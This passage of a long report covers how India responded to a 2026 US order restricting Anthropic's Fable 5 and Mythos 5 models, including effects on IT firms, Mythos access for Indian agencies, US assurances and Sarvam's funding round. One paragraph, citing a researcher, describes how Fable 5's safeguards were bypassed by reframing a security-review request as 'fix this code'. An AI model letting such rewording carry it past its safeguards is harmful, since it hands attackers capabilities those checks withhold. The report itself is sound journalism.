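Exemptions may not solve the problem either. Lutnick's June 26 exemption for Mythos 5 covered approved organisations and their foreign employees. But an Indian engineer who maintains an American bank's software usually works for TCS or Infosys, not the bank. Read literally, a similar exemption for the bank would cover its own Indian employees but not an outsourced engineer doing the same job.

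A long restriction could also reduce Indian firms' profits on existing contracts. Krithivasan said that AI typically lets TCS pass productivity gains of 10% to 15% on to customers, and that it can promise more of the gain early in a contract. Once TCS has promised a client lower prices on the assumption that its engineers have AI tools, it bears the cost if they lose those tools. Losing Fable 5 alone would not have wiped out these gains, because TCS was achieving them with earlier models, but an order covering every recent American model might.

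### Startups and individual developers

Small companies have fewer ways to cope when they suddenly lose access to an AI model. A startup with twelve engineers in three countries can't move the affected work to another team, and it may have only one AI supplier because it never had time to test a second. The Next Web reported that Vijay Rayapati, chief executive of the business-software company Atomicwork, was concerned about the precedent the order set for Indian companies that have teams in several countries and depend on American AI providers. The report doesn't attribute any outage at Atomicwork to the order.

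Other accounts are similarly general. Open Source For You's *Indian Startups Reassess Foreign AI Dependence After Fable 5* reported that founders feared operational trouble if they lost access to foreign models without warning, but it named none of them. Ashish Tandon, founder of the security company Indusface, was more definite. He said in an Indusface article about the risks of depending on foreign AI that "teams lost access overnight, with no warning and no recourse". His description of how the shutdown happened is accurate, but it doesn't show how many teams lost access or how much work they lost.

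The Open Source For You report also described Anthropic as withdrawing Fable 5 "for foreign nationals", which could mislead readers into thinking that American competitors still had it. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to disable both models "for all our customers". Americans complained too. The law firm Steptoe relayed an open letter in which security experts led by Alex Stamos protested that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". Even the organisations exempted on June 26 got back only Mythos 5. Losing Fable 5 therefore didn't put Indian startups at a disadvantage to rivals in San Francisco, even if the order treated them unfairly in law.

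The effect on developers depended on how far they had got with Fable 5. Each request a program sends to Claude names a particular model. If a developer had changed that name to Fable 5 on June 10, her requests would have started failing on the morning of Saturday, June 13, Indian time, until she or her software switched to another model. Switching to Claude Opus 4.8 could take minutes. A team partway through a very large rewrite of old code would have had more trouble, because Fable 5 was supposed to be much better at that kind of task.

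Few people in India had probably moved all their work to Fable 5 before the shutdown. Indian offices had about three working days with the model, then twelve without it. Forrester noted that ordinary subscribers could use it only with "significant utilization premiums", which probably discouraged some from relying on it entirely. Startups that had built on Claude before June, such as Emergent, had used other models, which the order did not restrict.

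People mostly lost work they had planned to do with Fable 5, along with some hours spent changing settings and retesting. The losses would have been far larger if the order had come a year after the launch, when companies had tuned their products to the model and retired the old versions.

Developers also had reason to worry because the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards began with an ordinary request. Forrester cites the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who said the bypass began with asking the model to "fix this code", after a request to review the code for security problems had triggered the safeguards. The full technique took several steps and some manual work, but many Indian developers pay for Claude to fix code.

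### What firms changed afterwards

Most of the advice consultants gave in June amounted to making models replaceable. Entrepreneur India summed up the principle as never letting "a capability you cannot control become load-bearing". The main technique is an abstraction layer, software that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. A claims system, for example, sends its request to this layer, which passes it to Claude, GPT or a model on the company's own machines. If one supplier becomes unavailable, engineers change the destination in one place instead of in hundreds of programs.

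Redirecting a request to another model is easier than making sure that model does the job well. Models differ in how they follow instructions and where they make mistakes, so a prompt that works well with Claude may produce poor results with Qwen. Satish Viswanathan, a former managing director at Accenture India, told Moneycontrol that firms may now have to test the same task on several models, rewrite their prompts, and rework the systems that look up a client's documents for the model to read. In a bank or hospital, somebody also has to check the second model as carefully as the first, and the client pays for all this work even though it hopes never to need the backup.

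In its agreement with Anthropic, TCS promised to write reusable add-ons for Anthropic's Claude Code, starting with claims decisions and lending advice. The industry knowledge in them could be useful with any model, but TCS would have to adapt the add-ons if it switched to another company's product.

The consultants' advice is sensible, though it also suits the people giving it. Phil Fersht, head of the research firm HFS Research, predicted that IT firms with expertise across many models would be the winners. Krithivasan similarly told investors in July that firms like TCS have a greater role when clients use several models. More complicated systems create more work for the companies that build them, so Indian IT firms may earn something from the risk that worries their clients.

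There is much less evidence that anyone changed supplier because of the order. TCS told investors in July that it had become Mistral's first partner among the global IT services firms, and that the two would build "sovereign and custom AI models" for companies. In the same quarter it launched a cloud service for European governments and regulated businesses that want control over where their data is held. Both moves reduce dependence on American companies, but TCS did not present either as a response to the order. Business Today already listed Mistral among TCS's partners while Fable 5 was offline, and TCS linked the cloud service to demand in Europe.

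An analyst on the same call asked whether clients who had overspent on AI might turn to open models such as China's DeepSeek. Krithivasan said TCS had been expecting companies to mix models "for quite some time", using large models for some work and small ones for the rest, and running some on their own premises. His answer, like the question, was largely about cost. In October, TCS reported growing demand for software that manages a company's AI agents, citing governance, cost and performance. A company that builds such a system to save money also gets some protection from a cutoff, so it is hard to say how much of the trend the order caused.

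The most specific report of a change came in early July, when *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that companies were increasingly evaluating two open-weight Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, told Gupta that these models can be significantly cheaper to run on computers in India and that firms can freely retrain them for their own purposes. He also warned that Washington might see widespread use of them as a political signal, which would be awkward for IT firms that earn much of their income from American clients.

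Gupta gives no numbers and names no company running such a trial, and a company that tests another model may not switch to it. The report predicts that firms that do migrate won't hurry back, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, retrain and go through regulatory certification again. The same work makes it hard to leave Claude in the first place. A regulated company that began testing Qwen on June 15 would have struggled to finish before Fable 5 returned on July 1.

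Forrester advised against just replacing an American supplier with a European or Chinese one, because the new supplier would also be subject to its own government. It recommended testing local and foreign models as backups and listing every program that relies on one particular model. An Indian firm can make that list in a few weeks without siding with Washington or Beijing. It would need the list anyway, because Anthropic and its competitors also retire old models for commercial reasons.

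## Indian agencies and banks: access to Mythos and American assurances

Indian software firms mostly used Claude to write code. Indian officials and banks had been asking since April for a different Anthropic model, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. It was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and officials wanted to use it to search India's own systems before an attacker could do so with a similar tool.

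### Why Mythos alarmed India in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) described a few, including a 17-year-old hole in FreeBSD, a server operating system, that let an outsider take full control of a machine. After the first instruction, the model found the hole and wrote a working attack without human help. In independent tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025.

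Early access matters because attackers can exploit flaws that defenders haven't fixed. If a bank searches its code in May and repairs what it finds, an attacker who gets a comparable model in December will have fewer flaws to exploit. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

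About 50 organisations got the model in April through Project Glasswing. They included Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, but no Indian bank, agency or technology company. India still benefited a little, since Indian banks that run Windows or Linux receive the same fixes as everyone else. But the American members had no particular reason to check the systems India built for itself, such as the Aadhaar identity system and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which handles more than 18 billion transactions a month. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that such a model could find mediocre flaws across Aadhaar and the network through which banks share customers' data within hours, and would not need one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar.

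Payment companies were among the first to ask for access. Ten days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which owns Paytm, were pressing Anthropic to let them test their own systems with Mythos.

On April 23, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman met the heads of banks, the IT minister and officials from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. Sitharaman called the threat "unprecedented" and acknowledged that little was known about Mythos. Banks were told to secure their systems, and the Indian Banks' Association was asked to create a way to respond to cyber threats. Three days later, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, told organisations to treat every newly disclosed flaw as exploitable within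 hours and to install critical repairs within a day.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. India's public-sector banks and government departments repair software far more slowly than that, according to ThePrint. Access to Mythos would have given slow repair teams a longer list of flaws without speeding up their work. Anthropic described the bottleneck as checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that such models find.

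An industry expert who spoke to ThePrint anonymously thought that an Indian-built model would not solve the problem either. Attackers would target ordinary banking software and operating systems, and the expert proposed that the companies that make them continuously attack and repair their own products. This is a fair objection to using the Mythos scare as an argument for sovereign AI, although those companies would still need a strong model, from India or elsewhere, to attack their products.

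### From talks to places in Project Glasswing

By late April, MeitY was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and Indian officials had also raised it with the U.S. government. cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reported that the discussions had reached operational and logistical arrangements. The officials were mainly concerned about banking networks, telecoms and the power grid.

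In late May, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that India was already testing some of its most sensitive public-facing financial and government software. Infosys and TCS were among the companies using a secure environment to check their products for weaknesses to Mythos, and Infosys wanted to develop fixes for Finacle, its widely used banking software. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) does not make clear whether the companies were running Mythos itself or preparing for attacks by it.

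On June 2, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose operators of power, water, health and communications systems, and suppliers whose code many others rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many Indian institutions are large enough that an attack on one could affect as many.

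Anthropic did not publish a list of countries, but TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* gave one that included India, citing a Financial Times report based on one unnamed person. Later that week, sources told the Indian press that government agencies and private firms in India had secured access, and that their number was "in the single digit for now". The report, carried in Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*, named no agency or firm. Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment.

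These anonymous accounts agree, so India probably had places in the programme. Fewer than ten places, shared between government and business, would have left out nearly all of India's banks. No large Indian IT firm was among the April partners, and the sources did not say whether TCS or Infosys was among the new ones. Their access also matters to banks, because one flaw in Finacle, Infosys's banking software, could expose every bank that runs it.

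The Indian organisations may also not yet have received the model when the June 12 order came. Anthropic required each new member to meet its security requirements first, and the order came ten days after the expansion. A government agency could easily take longer than that to complete the paperwork.

### Whether the order cut off Mythos Preview

On paper, the order did not affect the new Glasswing members' access. They had been promised Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, and Anthropic told customers that its other models would not be affected.

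In practice, some members kept Mythos Preview and at least one foreign agency did not get it. The American companies Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they still had the model, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which cited Bloomberg. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing before the order, and afterwards learned that it would not get access after all. (heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* counts ENISA among the participants that lost access, which suggests it already had the model. The Next Web describes an invitation that Anthropic withdrew.)

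The export rule didn't cover Mythos Preview, so it can't fully explain why ENISA was left out, although The Next Web thought the exclusion of a European agency but not American firms followed the rule. Anthropic may have become cautious about adding foreign members while it was negotiating with the Commerce Department, or officials may have informally asked it to wait. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, and its criteria for adding members remain unknown.

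Accounts conflict on what happened to the Indian members. In *Mythos Blocked*, an Economic Times podcast released on June 18, Chowdhury (2026) said that India had only just gained access to Mythos and "was suddenly cut off". The episode's description names no organisation that lost the model and attributes the cutoff to the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On July 1 the news agency PTI noted that Indian agencies and firms had recently received access, but did not report that they had lost it (HDFC Sky's *Anthropic Restores Access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models* (2026)).

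The best evidence comes from S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY. In early July he described India as one of the trusted countries exploring participation in Glasswing "so that we have access to these models", as Gupta quoted him. He probably would not have said this if the main government agencies were already using Mythos Preview. Like ENISA, they had most likely been approved in early June but did not yet have the model when the order arrived. A private Indian company could still have received Mythos Preview in those ten days and kept it. The public record does not settle this, and nobody has identified an Indian organisation that was using any Mythos model on June 12 and lost it.

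### A substitute "60-70% as capable"

The government tested its software with other models while it waited. Krishnan told a cybersecurity conference in early July that MeitY could now check critical code in-house with models "currently around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". He also wanted government departments to reserve at least 15% of their IT budgets for cybersecurity.

Krishnan did not explain how he reached the 60 to 70% figure or name the models. Reports differ on what the figure measures. According to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), which covers a speech at the same conference, he said existing models could carry out 60 to 70% of the testing exercise. Ten days later, the news agency IANS reported that the substitutes had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities.

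These are different claims. Suppose a tax portal contains 100 flaws that Mythos could find. If the substitutes are 60 to 70% as good at finding flaws, they would miss 30 to 40 of them, and an attacker with a model like Mythos needs to find only one of those. If the figure is instead the share of the testing work that the substitutes can do, the government can finish most of its checks now, but the rest may be the difficult ones for which it wanted Mythos.

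The 60 to 70% figure could also refer to results on the British tests. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, so a model 60 to 70% as capable might solve roughly 44% to 51%. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. A model that completes only 20 of those steps has not broken in, so calling it 63% as capable would be misleading. The official's estimate is best treated as a rough impression.

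The testing was probably useful anyway. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that CERT-In had set up an isolated "war room" where staff used the substitute models to find and fix flaws in code. Krishnan called it a "dry run" for Mythos's arrival. The work removed flaws that future attackers could have used, and it gave the agency practice in the checking and repair that Anthropic considers the bottleneck.

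It is much less clear whether the arrangement made India more independent. In his public remarks, Krishnan did not say whether the substitutes were American models reached over the internet, which Washington could restrict, or open-weight models running on Indian machines, which it could not cut off.

### What Washington promised

India took its complaint to Washington at the second Pax Silica summit in the last week of June, while both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still under the order. Pax Silica is a U.S.-led group of countries that want AI supply chains without China. Its members discuss minerals, chips, energy and data centres as well as models. India had joined in February but was not exempted from the order on June 12.

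Krishnan, who led the Indian delegation, said India wanted to know whether American AI could be a reliable source of technology because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". In ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he said the United States would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". He told the South China Morning Post that American officials had mentioned that access, once provided, would not be cut off, and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

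The difference between the two versions would matter in a dispute. A promise not to cut off access "once it is provided" would protect an Indian company already using Fable 5, but not CERT-In, which was still asking for Mythos. A promise to trusted partners could help CERT-In, but only if Washington counted India as one and kept doing so. Krishnan was the only official to publicly describe an assurance, and he sounded unsure whether he had been given one.

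The American account was vaguer. Jacob Helberg, the U.S. Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told the news agency ANI that the talks concerned national security and were not suitable for public discussion. He said the United States intended to continue "a gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models" that would be safe for itself, India and other trusted partners. Strikingly, he spoke of the government releasing a private company's products. ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026), which carried the remarks, contains no promise from Helberg that access would continue.

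Helberg's approach and Krishnan's request are partly compatible. Krishnan told Seth that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. With such a review, Indian companies might get a new model late but would have less reason to fear losing it afterwards. That would suit TCS, which needs to know that a tool will still work next month. It would suit CERT-In less, because a defender wants the newest model before attackers have anything comparable.

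Lutnick ended the order with two letters, the first dated a day after Krishnan's remarks. Both left him free to tighten access again. So after giving an oral assurance, the American government reserved in writing the freedom to do what India had asked it not to do.

Two Indian commentators wanted firmer guarantees of access. "India should not settle for discretionary access," Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta. He proposed that India ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least for published trusted-partner rules that build on Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra of AI&Beyond argued that case-by-case approval could turn access into a bargaining chip between the two governments, and suggested basing eligibility on country tiers.

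With published tiers, an Indian bank would at least know which tier applied to it before it built anything. Washington could still move India to a lower tier or exempt a particular model from the rules, but it would have to change a published rule openly, which is politically harder than sending one company a letter.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, India, the United States and eight other countries, including Singapore, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) described it as an agreement among Pax Silica partners to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. The declaration mainly concerns the physical side of AI, and Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI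 Supply Chains* (2026) reported that Helberg summarized its scope as semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing.

The declaration also covers software and technical knowledge, so it could in principle apply to model access. But Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) noted that the text gives no signatory automatic access to controlled technology. The countries plan to set up working groups, and the accompanying announcement proposed five areas for them, including innovation policy, AI adoption and supply-chain cooperation. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) called the result a "shared understanding" about economic security.

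No published text binds the United States to keep any AI model available to India. The June assurance was oral, and the November declaration does not contain the promise Krishnan described. The declaration also does not change American export law, so the Commerce Department could send Anthropic another letter without breaking any known commitment to India. India now has a regular forum for complaints, and the working groups could eventually write the kind of rules Narendran wanted.

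The declaration may also have some political value. The U.S. government wants Indian help with minerals and chip supply, which gives it a reason not to embarrass India with another sudden shutdown. But it had the same reason in June, four months after India joined Pax Silica, and still issued the order.

### Access as of December 2026

Talks over Mythos continued after the June 12 order ended. On July 13, Krishnan said access still depended on a formal process under negotiation, and he acknowledged that American export restrictions were a hurdle. The licence requirement was gone by then, so the practical obstacle was probably the approval of foreign members, which Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington.

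On November 3, IT ministry sources said CERT-In had gained access to Mythos and would start experimenting with it, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The sources did not say whether the version was Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or the September upgrade, and Anthropic has not described the arrangement publicly.

The agency planned to send the model a little data at a time because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The sources did not explain what they feared. One obvious risk is that CERT-In may have to show a system's code to a model on someone else's computers, and the model's answers would amount to a list of the system's weak points. The agency reportedly began with limited data in an isolated environment, which would reduce that risk.

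India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, therefore waited almost seven months after the April announcement for access. Anthropic estimated in June that many other developers would have models of this class between December 2026 and June 2027, which would give CERT-In a short head start over attackers at best. The June order explains only part of the delay, because India had already been outside the programme for two months when the order was issued, and CERT-In did not get access until four months after it ended.

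No Indian bank has publicly confirmed receiving Mythos, and neither have the payment companies that approached Anthropic in April. They can benefit indirectly if CERT-In finds flaws in software they use and passes on the fixes. They can also use Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code with the company's public models.

Indian institutions continued to work with Anthropic after the dispute. Mathrubhumi reported that Irina Ghose, who runs Anthropic's Indian business, said at a financial technology conference in Mumbai in September that the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) was building its AI platform on Claude. NPCI operates UPI, one of the systems that had seemed very exposed in April. On December 3, Anthropic announced plans for a laboratory in India to apply AI to public services and scientific research. The first projects could include government portals, according to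 Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (2026).

These projects make the assurance Krishnan brought back from Washington more important to India, because an order covering all of Anthropic's models would now affect the body that runs UPI.

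## Sarvam's funding round and how the order entered the case for it

Indian officials responded to the June 12 order by asking Washington for dependable access to American models. Sarvam's founders wanted India to build its own, and on June 15 the company announced new funding to do so. Much of the Indian press covered the order and the funding as one story, but Sarvam had been negotiating the deal since March, and the price had barely changed.

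### The terms

Sarvam announced the "first close" of its Series B round, with $234 million secured and the rest of its $300 million target still to be raised. The company's post-money valuation, which includes the new investment, was $1.5 billion.

HCLTech, which competes with TCS and Infosys, led the round with $150 million. It was buying 41,421 shares, or 10.46% of Sarvam, for ₹1,427.25 crore in cash, according to its notice to the Indian stock exchanges, *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026). HCLTech reported on June 25 that it had completed the purchase. The other new investor was Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm. Existing shareholders Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners also invested.

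Sarvam AI said it would use the money to train its next large model, meant for coding, cybersecurity and AI agents, and to pay for computing power to serve more customers. Raghavan told Agarwal the next day that some of the money would go to hiring. Sarvam then had just over 200 employees. He said the company had already arranged long-term access to chips but might need more. Sarvam did not say how it would divide the money.

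In early August, the American chipmaker Nvidia led an extension that completed the round and brought in slightly more than the remaining $66 million. Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026) put the extension at $74 million, and Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B* rounded it up to $75 million. Nvidia paid about $25 million for 1.66% of the company. Glade Brook Capital took 1.33%, and the investment firms Activate, Gaja Capital and Indigo Ventures also invested, along with several individuals and family offices.

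Sarvam raised about $308 million in June and August combined. The funding reduced HCLTech's stake to 9.95% and left the founders with a combined 38.44%, according to Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA*.

The $1.5 billion valuation seems to include all the money from the round. Paying $150 million for 10.46% values the company at about $1.43 billion, and adding the August money brings that to $1.51 billion. Either way, investors valued Sarvam at more than 300 times its revenue for the year to March 2026.

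The investors were paying for growth. In the June announcement, Sarvam said its voice and chat platform handled more than 2 million conversations a day, twice as many as two months earlier. Developers were sending its models 10 million requests a day, three times as many as three months earlier. An unnamed financial technology company was using its software to support 350,000 sales staff. BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* objected that such figures show adoption but not repeat business. The objection applies especially to two of Sarvam's largest examples, a telephone campaign to 45 million insurance policyholders and a survey of 17 million farmers, because both could be one-time orders.

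### Why HCLTech invested

HCLTech gave commercial reasons in its filing and did not mention the American order. It wanted to build language models that perform well for their price, for particular industries and clients around the world. It also planned to use Sarvam's multilingual technology outside India, and to sell locally run AI to governments and regulated businesses.

*Here's why HCLTech is betting $150 million on Sarvam* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how Sarvam builds general platforms and HCLTech builds products for particular industries on top of them. An insurer whose software HCLTech already runs could buy a claims assistant from it without dealing with Sarvam. HCLTech would sell its own products as well as install other companies' models. The arrangement also offers Sarvam, whose customers were mostly Indian, a route to foreign ones.

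HCLTech still has a partnership with OpenAI, whose models it uses in its consulting, engineering and cloud services, as FLAME University noted in an account of the Sarvam deal. HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, told Business Standard that Sarvam would let the company pursue the "sovereign AI" opportunity in banking, insurance and government. He also thought businesses might increasingly look beyond frontier models for specialised tasks. HCLTech can therefore offer OpenAI's models to clients that want the strongest general model, and something built with Sarvam to clients that want a smaller model or need to keep their data in India.

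A less flattering motive is fear of automation. Indian IT firms have spent three decades supplying skilled labour for technology mostly owned by others. If AI does much of that work, more of the profit may go to whoever owns the models and the data. BasisPoint Insight described HCLTech as investing to gain from that shift if it happens, and warned that few companies training large models make sustainable profits from them. This motive would have been just as strong without the U.S. order.

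HCLTech's shareholders seemed to like the deal. Free Press Journal reported that the shares rose 3.42% in early trading on June 16, while the Sensex, the Bombay exchange's main index, rose 0.29%. HCLTech's shares then gave up some of the gain.

### Whether the order caused the funding or raised the price

Moneycontrol reported on March 24 that Sarvam had started talks with HCLTech, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Accel. Two days later, exchange4media's *Sarvam AI in discussions for $250M investment from Nvidia, Accel and HCLTech* (2026) put the round at $200 million to $250 million and the valuation at about $1.5 billion. HCLTech said it did not respond to market speculation, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI To Raise $250Mn from Nvidia, Accel & HCLTech*. By April 1, Accel had dropped out and Bessemer was negotiating.

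In mid-May, about four weeks before the order, Outlook Business relayed a Moneycontrol report that described the final deal almost exactly. HCLTech would lead a $300 million round at a $1.5 billion post-money valuation and invest around $150 million. Bessemer would add $50 million, and Nvidia, Glade Brook, Activate and others would invest the other $100 million. Outlook Business' *India’s Sarvam AI Eyes $350 Mn Round Backed by Nvidia, Amazon* recounted an Economic Times report, also from before the order, that investors had signed term sheets, which set out a deal's main terms.

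The order did not cause the round. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic early on a Saturday morning, India time, and HCLTech disclosed its investment at 5:30 p.m. that Monday. A weekend is too short to negotiate a $150 million share purchase from scratch, and the press had reported the same amount a month earlier.

The possibility that the order hurried a hesitant investor into signing is harder to rule out. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI Nears Mega Fundraise to Take on Global AI Giants* cited a Bloomberg report from the spring that the round could close within about a week, and it took longer. But no investor has said that the order was decisive, and the May report said the round was expected to close in the "coming weeks", which it did.

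Amazon and Prosperity7 Ventures appeared in the spring reports but not among the investors announced in June or August. No report connects Amazon's absence to its part in the dispute over Fable 5.

If the order brought in any new investors, they probably joined in August. The May report had named Nvidia, Glade Brook and Activate, but not Gaja Capital, Indigo Ventures or the individuals. Nvidia and Glade Brook paid about ₹428 crore of the roughly ₹698 crore raised in the extension. That leaves about ₹270 crore ($28 million) for everyone else, including Activate, so the newcomers supplied less than a tenth of the whole round. Some of them may have been in talks before June.

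The order did not visibly raise the price either. The valuation was about $1.5 billion in both March and June. HCLTech's filing implies a price of about ₹344,570 a share, and Kanchwala's article gives the same price for the shares Sarvam issued in August. Most of the August shares were preference shares, whose holders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or fails, so the later investors may have got slightly more for the same money.

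The August price is weaker evidence than the March one. Nvidia and the others were completing a round whose terms were already set, so they may have paid the June price even if they thought the order had made Sarvam more valuable. Sarvam's next round will be a better test of whether investors think it did.

Sarvam's valuation had risen sharply since 2023, but reports disagree on how much. Outlook Business's May account called $1.5 billion a sevenfold increase from 2023, which implies a valuation of about $214 million that year. Another Outlook Business report, based on the Economic Times, gave $110 million for 2023, which would make the increase nearly fourteenfold. Both could be right if they refer to different dates or if only one includes the money invested at the time, but neither explains its figure. The 2023 valuation is best given as between $110 million and $214 million. Investors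 had agreed to most or all of the increase before the order, whichever figure is correct.

### How the order changed the description of the deal

The order most clearly affected how people talked about Sarvam. On June 14, the day before the announcement, Outlook Business covered the order and Sarvam's advanced funding talks in one article. It quoted Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, who wrote that "technology is the ultimate weapon" and urged Indian organisations to explore smaller domestic and open-source models.

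The article also named Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed and Aakrit Vaish of Activate among those who saw the order as a warning about foreign AI. Lightspeed already owned part of Sarvam. Activate had been on the list of expected investors since May, and in August Vaish described its investment in Sarvam as the firm's largest commitment to any company. They may well have believed what they said, but they also stood to gain if others came to believe it. (Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, who has long favoured building applications over competing to build the largest models, appeared on the other side.)

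After the funding announcement, The Federal's *Sarvam turns unicorn as India’s AI alarm grows* linked the funding to the U.S. order under the heading "Timing couldn't be sharper". A unicorn is a private start-up worth at least $1 billion. The article called Sarvam's pitch precisely the answer Indian policymakers had been looking for. It did not claim that the order had led to the investment, but a reader who had missed the spring reports could easily have thought so.

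Sarvam and HCLTech were more restrained in their June 15 announcement, which did not mention the order, Anthropic or the United States government. In it, Vijayakumar spoke of "India's trusted and globally competitive AI ecosystem". The announcement called Sarvam a "sovereign AI" company several times, but Sarvam had described itself that way for months. The planned model for coding and cybersecurity was probably not a response to the order, even though it would serve needs that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also served, because a company is unlikely to rewrite its research plans over a weekend.

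### Raghavan's warning before and after the order

Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) tied the order most directly to Sarvam's argument, reporting that the restriction had "lent weight" to Vivek Raghavan's warning of "technological colonisation". Business Today published it at 2:16 p.m. Indian time on June 15, more than three hours before HCLTech disclosed the deal, so the connection did not depend on the funding announcement.

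Raghavan had used the phrase three months earlier, in the interview that Business Today published on March 16. The interview took place a few days after the India AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting in New Delhi, where he had made the same point on stage on February 20. Unless India understood AI from its foundations, he said there, "we will become a digital colony which is dependent on other countries". The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

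The argument predates both phrases. Chintapali (2025), in *Making GenAI For India Scale*, interviewed Raghavan about India's need for sovereign AI in April 2025. That August, Raghavan (2025), in *India needs a sovereign AI ecosystem*, argued for Indian AI on grounds of control and resilience, and rejected isolation. He had been making the case in public for at least 14 months when the order came.

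However, the order supports only part of what Raghavan had said. In February and March, he was talking in terms of decades. He feared that India would merely consume technology that others designed, which could happen even if American companies never turned away an Indian customer. He compared AI to Aadhaar, where India had replaced proprietary technology with its own. He did not predict in the speech or the interview that Washington would withdraw a model overnight. The March article warned that countries without their own chips would be "hostage to export restrictions", but those were the magazine's words and concerned hardware. Still, his central warning was about dependence on other countries, and in June users saw one way it could hurt them.

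Raghavan spoke with more urgency in his June 16 interview with Agarwal. He said it was becoming very clear that "we can't rely on anybody else", and pointed to recent American directives on technology exports. He said India had to catch up with the United States and China, and would probably need more investment than it had. He wanted policymakers and investors to back a few "national champions" with enough capital for the long term.

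Sarvam would be an obvious candidate for national champion, and it still had $66 million of its round to raise. Raghavan's interest in the outcome does not make his argument wrong, but the order alone does not fully support his conclusion, because an Indian bank worried about another cutoff could download an open-weight model instead of relying on a national champion. He also argued, as he had since before the order, that Indians who rely on foreign platforms may lose the chance to improve their own models.

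Kumar had commented on the order before the deal became public, but when the August funding arrived he focused more on the technology. He wrote in a LinkedIn post, quoted by Entrepreneur India, that he was most excited about "our shot at building frontier-class AI systems from India".

### Sarvam's business since June

Sarvam spent the summer trying to turn the attention into customers. On July 30 it held its first Epoch conference, where it announced prices for its 105-billion-parameter model and presented a platform on which banks, government departments and start-ups could build their own products. Kanchwala reported that a private preview would follow in August.

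On July 31, IBM (2026) and Sarvam announced that they would work together on AI for central and state governments, public-sector organisations and regulated companies. IBM supplies Sovereign Core, software meant to give customers control over their data and how their systems run, and Sarvam supplies the language and voice models. Kumar gave the example of a citizen who could claim a benefit or resolve a grievance by telephone in her own language. Government departments can work through the practical problems at IBM's centre in Lucknow before they deploy such a system.

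The agreement covers demonstrations and pilots, and the companies did not name a customer or say how much the work is worth. It shows that an established supplier to governments thought "sovereign AI" was worth selling in India. Like the funding round, it also shows that Sarvam often reaches customers through companies that work with American AI or are American.

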